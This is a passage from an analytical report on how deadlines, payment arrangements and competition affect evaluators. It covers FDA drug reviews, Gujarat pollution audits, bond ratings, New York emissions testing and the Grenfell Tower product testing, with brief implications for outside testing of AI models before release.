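Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Among the drugs reviewed under deadlines, those approved in the final two months before the deadline seemed even less likely to go before a committee, but only one of two statistical models showed this clearly. If this explanation is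 right, the main danger is that the agency approves a reasonable drug without a needed warning, so patients and doctors have no way to know about the risk.

### The agency's reply

The FDA published its own count of 314 new drugs that it received between 1993 and 2004. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw five of the 88 deadline drugs (5.7 per cent) and six of the other 226 (2.7 per cent). About 11.4 per cent of the deadline drugs and 8.4 per cent of the rest received new boxed warnings. Neither gap was statistically significant. If timing made no difference, chance would produce a withdrawal gap like this about one time in five.

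This supports the agency less than it may seem to. Both gaps run in the direction Carpenter's group reported, and the withdrawal rate is twice as high for the deadline drugs. But the agency is right that the numbers are fragile. There were only 11 withdrawals in total, and classifying a single withdrawn drug in the other group would have changed the rates to 4.6 and 3.1 per cent.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors, and that with clean data the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, an overlapping group, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), followed 219 drugs until July 2016, by which time 11 had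 left the market for safety reasons and 30 had new boxed warnings. They found no association between these outcomes and the timing of the review, and concluded that reviewers could not have predicted the problems from the data they had.

That is a serious objection, because another month with the application would not reveal a side effect that appears only after a great many people have taken the drug. However, the 2017 study covers only drugs that companies submitted from late November 1997 onwards. Three of the five deadline drugs on the agency's own list of withdrawals (Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar) were submitted in 1996, so the study leaves out most of the cases that started the argument. It also tested only information that is easy to quantify, so it cannot address labels and advisory committees very well.

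Another reason to doubt that deadlines push bad drugs onto the market is that a reviewer who is unsure on the last day can also meet the deadline by sending the application back to the company. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such a rejection carries much less risk to the agency's reputation. They left rejected drugs out of their analysis, partly because the agency did not release consistent data on them. They could therefore observe hasty approvals but not hasty refusals, which may have been just as common and would have harmed patients in a different way.

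The threshold effect at the FDA is about as well established as effects of this kind can be. The harm is plausible, but disagreement over it has lasted, largely because so few drugs have been withdrawn.

### Hurrying without a target

Regulators also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that December accounts for 15 per cent of US drug approvals, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surge at the ends of months, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in East Asia. Cohen, Gurun and Li know of no country that formally evaluates its drug regulators on year-end output. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a quota would produce a rush in September rather than December.

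Drugs approved in December had more reported side effects, including deaths, even after adjusting for the disease, market size and priority status. They did not seem unusually novel or hard to review. The December surge in approvals was larger in years when the agency had approved few drugs in earlier months, and drugs approved in those Decembers had even worse safety records. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators are trying to finish pending reviews before the year ends, and that they lean towards approval because the number of approvals is visible immediately while side effects take years to emerge. The FDA often cites that number when it asks Congress for money.

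This evidence gives mixed support to the predictions about commercial measures. An informal count of approvals, which is still a throughput measure, seems to affect behaviour without any contract or penalty. But people also like to finish things before a holiday, so a rush at the end of a period is poor evidence, by itself, that a formal target caused it.

Patent examiners provide a cleaner comparison, because the US patent office sets how long they may spend on an application and cuts that time with each promotion. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used this rule in a 2017 article in The Review of Economics and Statistics, which followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. With less time, the same examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. The comparison isn't perfect, because promotion also brings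 seniority and confidence, which could make an examiner more willing to grant patents. But it shows how the same person does the same job under different time limits, which nobody has managed to do for drug reviewers, and it measures the quality of many thousands of decisions rather than relying on 11 withdrawals.

### What faster approval gained

Reviews got much faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports a median review time of 26.6 months before the Act and 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022. Review times also became more predictable. The middle half once spanned almost two years and now spans about four months. Getting a drug almost a year and a half sooner is a very large gain for a patient with a disease that is progressing quickly, and an account of the deadlines that mentions only the withdrawals omits this benefit.

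In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) compared the benefits and harms of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. They used drug sales to estimate the value of earlier access, then converted that value into life-years. They estimated that the Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that at most 56,000 were lost. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes to the Act all the harm from drugs that were submitted in its first two five-year terms and later withdrawn, and assumes that those drugs helped nobody.

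Even at the least favourable end of both estimates, the Act produced a net gain of 84,000 life-years. However, the upper bound on harm covers only withdrawn drugs. It leaves out drugs that stay on sale at the wrong dose or without an important warning, which is the harm that rushed labelling would mostly cause. The article *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted both boxed warnings and withdrawals, and found 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the Act, compared with 21.2 before it. Methods for detecting side effects improved over the same years, so the whole increase should not be attributed to speed.

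No one can say how much of the gain came from the deadlines, because Congress introduced them together with fees that paid for more staff. The FDA's drug review centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and more reviewers would have shortened the queue even without deadlines. No comparable country or department received the money without the deadlines.

### A model of divided effort

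Carpenter and colleagues explain the FDA's position by what outsiders can observe. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency is quickly punished for it, whereas a poor decision is hard to measure and may take years to damage the agency, if it ever does. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general model of this situation, in which an employee has two tasks and the employer can measure only one.

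Suppose the employee puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the other. The effort costs the employee C(t₁, t₂), in fatigue and in time lost to other things. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus b for each unit of measured work, and nothing extra for the other task. Leaving aside the risk that the measurements are noisy, the employee chooses t₁ and t₂ to make this as large as possible:

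b·t₁ − C(t₁, t₂)

The employee does more measured work until one further unit would cost as much as the bonus is worth, and does more unmeasured work until one further unit would be a burden. Most people will do a fair amount before that point, because they take some interest in their jobs. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the cost of one more unit of each task, the two conditions are C₁ = b and C₂ = 0. A little calculus then gives the effect of a larger bonus on the unmeasured task:

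change in t₂ per unit of b = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive whenever the employee has a single best choice of this kind, so the sign depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder it becomes to do more of one task as the employee does more of the other. If both tasks draw on the same working day, C₁₂ is positive, and a stronger reward for the measured task reduces effort on the other one, even though nobody in the model is lazy or dishonest. The employer may do best to offer no bonus, even for a task it can measure perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to help explain why so many jobs pay a flat salary.

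The result holds only if the tasks compete. If measured work helps with unmeasured work, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus improves both. This may have been nearly true in English emergency departments, where seeing patients sooner was part of treating them well. The conflict also eases if the employer supplies more hours along with the target, as the user fees did. An evaluator whose quota rises while its staff stays fixed has neither advantage.

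### When a review is a gate

The model shows where effort goes, but not whether the public is worse off as a result. That depends on what happens to products that nobody has reviewed yet.

Suppose 20 products are waiting for review, each with one serious fault, and an evaluator has 100 hours. If the evaluator spends h hours on a product, it finds the fault with probability 1 − e^(−h/10). The chance is 39 per cent after five hours, 63 per cent after ten and 86 per cent after 20, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The evaluator divides its time equally among the products it reviews, and the makers fix every fault it finds before they release the products.

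| Products reviewed | Hours on each | Faults found | Faults released if unreviewed products are held back | Faults released if unreviewed products go out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

A manager who counts completed reviews will push the evaluator towards the bottom row. The number of faults found also rises down the table, so the policy would seem to be working. If no product can go on sale without review, the policy is bad for safety. Going from five reviews to 20 finds 3.6 more faults but puts 15 more products on sale, and the number of faults reaching the public rises from 0.7 to 12.1. If the products would have gone on sale anyway, the same change reduces that number from 15.7 to 12.1.

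Drugs cannot be sold until the FDA approves them, so the fourth column describes its problem. The column leaves out the harm from holding products back, which patients complained about in the 1980s. Increasing the number of reviews from five to 20 releases about 0.76 extra faults for each extra product, so it is worthwhile only if the average product's benefit exceeds about three-quarters of the harm from a fault. It might well be for a drug that treats an otherwise fatal disease. Extra staff improve this trade-off considerably. With 200 hours instead of 100, the evaluator could review ten products for 20 hours each and release about 1.4 faults, the same rate per product as with five reviews in 100 hours.

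The example also assumes that short reviews find some faults. If the evaluator needed five hours to understand each product before looking for faults, 20 reviews would find none, while either five or ten reviews would find about 3.9 in total. A high quota would then be useless even where a product's release does not depend on review.

Voluntary testing of AI models usually belongs in the last column, because the developer can release a model whether or not the testers have finished. A voluntary testing body might do some good by testing more models less thoroughly, particularly if it would otherwise spend all its time on one company's models while others released theirs untested. Critics of throughput targets can easily miss this if they reason from drug approval or building inspection. The benefit shrinks if developers ignore some of the testers' findings. If they fix only half of the faults,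 increasing the number of reviews from five to 20 lowers the number released from 17.8 to 16.1. If they fix none, the number of reviews makes no difference.

Deadlines also work differently when evaluators cannot block a release. If FDA reviewers run late, the drug stays off the market and the company bears the cost of the delay. But an AI model that is tested voluntarily can come out before the testers finish, as could happen under the US government's window for testing models before release, and the testers then lose their chance to influence it. This gives them a strong reason to hurry even if nobody judges them by the number of reports they produce.

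A voluntary test can become a requirement in practice if customers, insurers or ministers refuse to use a model until an outside body has examined it. Completing the review then allows the model to be used in hospitals and government offices, so a body that rushes through 20 reviews will miss faults that a slower one would have caught.

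## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the question of who pays

Factories, borrowers and motorists can often change auditors, unlike drug companies, which face the FDA. It is hard to test whether this makes auditors lenient, because someone has to repeat an audit to check its accuracy. Four economists arranged such repeat audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, between 2009 and 2011.

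### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired a certified audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit the conflict of interest, the court capped each audit team at 15 factories a year, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. A factory that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

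*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed the audit results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (a little under $500) for an audit, but the visits, sampling and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore cannot have taken all the samples they reported. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory look. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

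To find out how wrong the audits were, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to do back-checks, which were unannounced visits to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The audits and back-checks differed most for suspended particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The table gives the results for factories under the normal rules.

| Particulate reading | Auditors | Back-checks |
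|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the legal limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Innocent explanations for the bunching below the limit don't fit the back-checks. If factories had spent just enough on filters to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet, the back-checks would have bunched there too. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

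Auditors booked their visits in advance, so some factories may have run more cleanly on the day, which could explain part of the gap. But that would not easily put nearly three-quarters of readings in one narrow band, and the low price of an audit suggests that many of the numbers were invented.

### New rules for half the factories

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors.

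Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, whatever the report contained. This was enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit. The colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

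In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of the back-check readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings are spread, puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the scores for water and for air, then took the mean of the two. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks scored zero. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so bias hurt an auditor's score more than carelessness did. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

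False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not disappear. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks. About three in ten factories in each group filed no audit, and adjusting for the kinds of factory that did file reduces the fall to 19 points.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. In the second year, 15 of the 34 active firms did. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a factory under the new rules than at one that had hired it directly. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

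About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the factories had long records of violations.

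Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Compliance rose so little because the violations were large. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and the standard deviation was 203 among factories whose waste received no further treatment. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations is therefore about 43 milligrams per litre. That is more than the limit itself, but a factory discharging 300 milligrams per litre could cut that much and still be far above the limit.

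The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made nearly all the reductions in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed factories' behaviour, but apparently only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

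### Choice, money or checking

The experiment shows that the reforms worked as a package, but not which of them were responsible. Every factory in the reform group got the same changes because the sample was too small to test each change separately. The debate is usually about who pays the auditor, but the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone repeated the measurements.

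The new fee of 45,000 rupees was nearly double the usual price. Auditors may have cheated before mainly because price competition left them too little money to do the work. That would support the prediction that cost cutting lowers quality where the buyer cannot see it, rather than the prediction that auditors flatter whoever pays them. However, Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the job properly cost a firm about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while it earned only 21,000 more. So although the higher fee made honest work affordable, an auditor who cared only about immediate profit would have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers.

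The experiment also offers some evidence about the other parts. When accuracy pay began in January 2010, pollution in the reform group's audit reports rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, after falling for most of a year. Nobody randomised the timing, so anything else that changed for the reform group that month could also have contributed. Late in the experiment, the colleges also began back-checking factories under the old rules, and audit firms that had recently been checked reported more accurately at those factories. This suggests that the risk of a check matters even when the client still pays the auditor.

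Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can share a generous fee with the factory in return for being spared the work. If factories can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business, and occasional back-checks may not outweigh that incentive. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling. This is economic reasoning rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason to doubt that adopting one of the four parts would bring a quarter of the benefit.

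The Indian policy blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought an expensive trial was hardly needed, since independent auditors would obviously do better than auditors hired by polluters, and some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. This criticism is fair about the direction of the result, but less so about its size or the fall in pollution, which did not follow automatically from better reports. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

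### When a rating agency changed its customers

Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, offer a simpler test of whether it matters who pays. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) went on charging investors until July 1974. For those four years the two agencies graded many of the same bonds but were paid by different customers, so S&P's ratings provide a benchmark for Moody's.

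*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change, because the study compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. A 2011 summary of the work put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. This cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which was worth $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

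S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers were weaker and so had more to gain from a better grade. Something else may have changed at S&P in 1974, but it would have to explain why only these ratings rose.

A higher rating may be just as accurate. Jiang and colleagues show that S&P became more generous relative to Moody's, which issuers were already paying. For a bond, the equivalent of a back-check is whether the borrower later defaults. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies switched to charging issuers, their ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Its explanation is that paying clients share private information. Both findings could be true, since an agency might inflate its clients' ratings by a similar amount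 while becoming better at telling strong clients from weak ones.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules often require investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants a high yield may also want a generous rating. The central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat did not stand to gain from a particular result. Independence therefore depends on whether the payer, even an outside one, gains from a particular result.

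### Competing to pass cars

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do it. The state fixes the price, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals nearby were more lenient.

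Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, Bennett and colleagues estimate that this amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should fail. The first rival station had about three times that effect, and pass rates seemed to keep rising up to the sixth.

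The motive was probably to win future repair work. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a single car can need more than $2,000 of servicing and repairs annually.

The case for cheating rests on where the effect appears, because stations are not located at random and nobody retested the cars. The effect is absent at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of utilities and city governments, which have no customers to lose. It is also absent for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch stations. It is concentrated in cars built before 2001, because looser test rules for those cars made it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer. Local differences in air quality or driving habits would not easily produce all of these patterns.

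Nearby rivals raised pass rates about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. With no rivals nearby, new stations passed a slightly smaller share of cars than established ones, and the study's coefficients imply that they passed a larger share only when they had about five rivals. Leniency persisted even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

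CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which competitive pressure deterred corporate misconduct, and firms facing it spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Competition therefore does not generally make companies dishonest. The difference probably lies in what customers want. Customers can leave a firm when they learn its goods are unsafe, but a driver with a faulty car leaves a garage that inspects it honestly. The doctrine that rivalry raises standards holds for evaluators only if the people choosing them want accurate answers.

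### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that a certificate is worth buying only if other people believe it. They see repeat business as a safeguard, because an auditor who passes everyone will eventually have no buyers, and one who expects to be in business for years should protect its reputation.

There is some support for this even in Gujarat. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared 17 audit firms that factories had hired for themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, but the firms ranged from unbiased to very inaccurate. The accurate firms survived and seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with a fee about 12 per cent higher and 22 per cent fewer costly penalties for the client. The likely explanation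 is that relatively clean factories hired strict auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. The head of the regulator said that the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

The sample is tiny, and the difference in fees could be chance. Demand for good auditors also did not fix the system, since most factories preferred a lenient report. Still, the study suggests that reputation works only if the people who rely on the report can tell accurate auditors from lenient ones and treat the two groups' clients differently. Some clients must also have good results that they want to prove. New York's garages don't meet this last condition, because a driver whose car is clean gets the same pass as everyone else and gains nothing from a strict test.

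Bond investors come closer to meeting these conditions, because they can watch which borrowers default. Even so, Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency got better ratings, other things being equal, but were no less likely to default. Investors partly allowed for this by paying less for those companies' bonds, which reduced the benefit of a flattering rating but didn't stop agencies from giving one.

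An auditor's interest in repeat business from a client can therefore conflict with its interest in a good reputation among outsiders. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Concentrated markets might help, because a large auditor has more business to lose in a scandal, but Duflo and colleagues note that recent American experience shows that even very concentrated markets can fail to keep reports reliable without a regulator watching.

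### A checklist for auditor independence

The Gujarat regulator adopted some of the trial's reforms. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the trial, reports that new guidelines from 2015 require auditors to be assigned at random. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set auditors' fees in advance. National rules that followed in August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. But Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a central or pooled fee so that the audited body does not pay its auditor directly.

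Other industries would have to adapt the model. An auditor may need months to understand a bank's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. Raji and colleagues, who recommend that a regulator or central fund stand between AI companies and their auditors, report mixed evidence on forcing auditors to rotate, since a newcomer is less friendly with the client but also knows less about it. Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. It worked with pollution because a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. Where nobody can establish the right answer, a bonus would have to reward some substitute for accuracy, and auditors would learn to aim for that instead of accuracy.

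| Feature | Question to ask | A warning sign from these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment | Can the audited organisation pick or replace its auditor? | New York drivers can take a failed car to another garage |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Does a payer with no stake in the result cover the full cost of the work? | Gujarat's factories paid 24,000 rupees for work that cost about 40,000 |
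| Back-checks | Does an independent team repeat a random sample of the work without warning? | Gujarat's auditors could report samples they had never taken |
| Pay for accuracy | Does the auditor earn more by being right than by being agreeable? | S&P raised its ratings most where issuers' fees or needs were greatest |

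## Commercial testing of building products before the Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in combustible insulation and cladding panels. Laboratories had tested these products, certifiers had vouched for them and a building inspector had passed the finished work. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, examined how this happened. Its findings on the testers and certifiers are mostly in *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), one volume of its final report.

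The Grenfell inquiry examined a single disaster, so it has no comparison group, and it started from a known failure. But it questioned the testers and read their emails, which gives better evidence of motive than a statistical study of drug reviewers or garages.

### A national laboratory that needed customers

For 80 years the Building Research Establishment (BRE) was Britain's national centre for building science. The government privatised it in 1997, and since then it has had to win commercial clients and bid for government research contracts, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25*. It kept much of its official standing, and the ministry responsible for building regulations paid it to investigate fires, do research and help draft the fire guidance. Manufacturers also paid it to test their products.

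The most important test for cladding was BS 8414. The laboratory builds a section of wall on a tall rig, lights a fire at the bottom and measures how far the flames and heat spread. English guidance generally ruled out plastic foam insulation on buildings over 18 metres high, but a builder could still use it if the complete wall passed this test. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that a pass covered only the exact wall tested, including the type of rivet and the gaps between panels. Companies selling foam had an interest in presenting a pass as approval of the foam itself.

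BRE had devised the test, and for many years it was the only British organisation that could carry it out. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* reprints the Inquiry's conclusions about BRE's testing. Staff did not properly check that the materials delivered, or the wall as built, matched the client's drawings, and nobody had trained them to read the drawings. In 2004 a senior scientist advised Kingspan, an insulation manufacturer, on how to pass. After a disastrous test in 2007, BRE told Kingspan privately that its insulation had kept burning after the flame source was out. As Kingspan wished, BRE's report said only that the wall as a whole had failed.

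### One product, from test to tower

Celotex, a rival of Kingspan, made a foam board called FR5000. In 2012 it asked Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university, to get the board used on tall buildings. Roper found that Kingspan was selling its own foam, K15, for many designs of tall building on the basis of one successful test. He told his manager that doing the right thing would require "a complete re-education of the market".

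Celotex's first test, in February 2014, failed after 26 minutes when flames came over the top of the rig. For the second, in May, Celotex used thicker outer panels and added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards beside the heat sensors and at the top of the rig. It covered the boards with thinner panels. The wall passed, although nobody would have built a real wall that way.

Philip Clark, who ran the tests at BRE, denied knowing about the extra boards, but the Inquiry concluded that he did know. He had signed for the thinner panels, and his head camera recorded him remarking on the effect of "the board" on the flames. He left the boards out of his report. Celotex asked him to remove a photograph that showed them, but the photograph stayed in the report, and two colleagues approved it without asking what the white layer was.

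Celotex renamed the product RS5000 and advertised it as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres. It also applied for a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the organisation for councils' building inspectors, which promoted its certificates to manufacturers as a "fast track" past those inspectors. LABC's assessor drafted the certificate using Celotex's wording, including a typing error, before LABC had received BRE's report on the wall. When the report arrived, the assessor asked whether the certificate should cover only the wall tested. A manager agreed, but the version issued on 21 August 2014 implied general approval. Six days later, Celotex sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower.

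| Step | Possible commercial motive | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Celotex seeks a pass for tall buildings | Sales lost to Kingspan | Documented: an internal paper counted 70,000 square metres of missed sales in about six months |
| BRE's report omits the boards | Keeping a client happy | Inferred: Clark had nothing to gain personally |
| BRE's reviewers miss the omission | None found | The Inquiry blamed a lack of curiosity and a weak review system |
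| LABC issues a broad certificate | Winning manufacturers' business | Documented in its dealings with Kingspan; with Celotex, the evidence points mainly to misunderstanding |
| Celotex conceals the boards from buyers | Wider sales | Documented: a manager admitted that mentioning them would have shown the test was unrepresentative |

The commercial explanation is therefore weakest for the laboratory. The Inquiry wrote that at BRE "scientific rigour and independence were sacrificed in favour of financial sustainability", but it based this finding on BRE's growing closeness to its clients, rather than on a bonus or an instruction to Clark. Celotex could not have taken the test to another British laboratory, but a laboratory without competitors may still want a client to try again after a failed test. Celotex could have given up instead, and Roper did not expect to get the money for a second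 attempt.

There is more direct evidence of commercial concern at a senior level in BRE. In July 2014 an industry group invited Debbie Smith, a senior BRE scientist, to a meeting about combustible insulation on tall blocks of flats. The Inquiry concluded, as reported in The Construction Index, that Smith was alarmed at the threat to BRE's position as the leading adviser on the subject, and that this showed a desire to put status and business ahead of public safety.

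### Certificates and competing inspectors

The insulation helped the fire spread, but the main cause was the aluminium panels in front of it. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. Arconic made them under the name Reynobond, and the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products for a fee, issued their certificate.

The fire certificates that Arconic gave the BBA covered panels riveted to the wall, whereas Grenfell's panels were folded into "cassettes" and hung on rails. The BBA negotiated the wording of its own certificate with Arconic, and kept certifying the panels even though Arconic did not answer its requests for information between 2013 and 2015. In 2013 the BBA also stated that Kingspan's K15 foam met the guidance for materials of limited combustibility, which was plainly wrong. It learned of the mistake in 2014 but did not record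 it as a serious failure or report it to the body that oversaw its work. All this is consistent with a reluctance to upset clients, but ignorance and poor management could also explain much of it.

In August 2014 David Ewing, who managed LABC's certificates, received an email from a colleague who worried that many buildings might contain Kingspan's K15 that inspectors should not have accepted. Ewing replied that Kingspan had done further tests, although LABC had not seen the results. He added that he was preparing a quotation for certifying up to 30 other Kingspan products and was keen to win the work. LABC extended the K15 certificate through the autumn without the missing evidence, and Ewing later accepted that this was preferential treatment.

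Developers in England could also choose their building inspector, either the local council or a licensed private firm. The largest private inspector, the National House Building Council (NHBC), did about 60 per cent of private firms' residential work. By November 2013 its specialists knew that K15 was combustible and that most of the walls they were approving differed from the one Kingspan had tested. A surveyor warned that refusing K15 would cause a major problem with customers. NHBC kept accepting K15 until February 2015, and after that still accepted it on projects begun before 2014.

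Steve Evans, NHBC's building control manager, eventually conceded that customers' likely reaction had been a reason for the delay. NHBC's fire engineer, John Lewis, gave another reason, which was that there seemed little point in refusing K15 when council inspectors would probably approve it. New York's garages face the same problem, since the only strict inspector may lose the customer without making anyone safer.

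In July 2016 NHBC told builders that it would accept some common wall designs containing combustible materials without a separate assessment of each, partly because reviewing so many similar assessments was an administrative burden. This is a familiar kind of output distortion, because NHBC saved staff time by removing the work that might have found a fault.

Private inspectors are not always more lenient than public ones. NHBC refused to accept RS5000 in 2014 and 2015, after LABC, an organisation of public inspectors, had certified it. NHBC also had no part in the Grenfell refurbishment, which a council inspector passed. It distributes no profits to shareholders, although it owns a profit-making inspection company. Dependence on customers' fees seems to matter more here than private ownership.

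The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which is also non-profit, was supposed to oversee the organisations that tested and certified building products. It gets most of its money from the organisations it accredits, and accreditation is voluntary. Its policy was to watch each kind of test at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it watched BRE carry out only one BS 8414 test. It relied heavily on BRE's internal audits, the indirect kind of checking that Power described, even though its own assessors repeatedly found those audits inadequate. In 2021, after BRE objected to a critical assessment, UKAS replaced it with a milder version and then withdrew that too, although its next assessment was again critical.

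### What a contract cannot specify

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should employ people to provide a service and when it should hire a private contractor. In their model, whoever manages the service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to save money, some of which damage quality. The government cannot list these changes in a contract beforehand because nobody has thought of them yet, so the outcome depends on who can make them without asking permission.

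Let e be the effort the manager puts into cutting costs, and i the effort put into improvements, both measured in money. The cuts save c(e) and do harm worth b(e), and the improvements are worth β(i). Leaving out fixed payments, each side tries to make the following as large as possible:

private contractor: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

public manager: (λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

society: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

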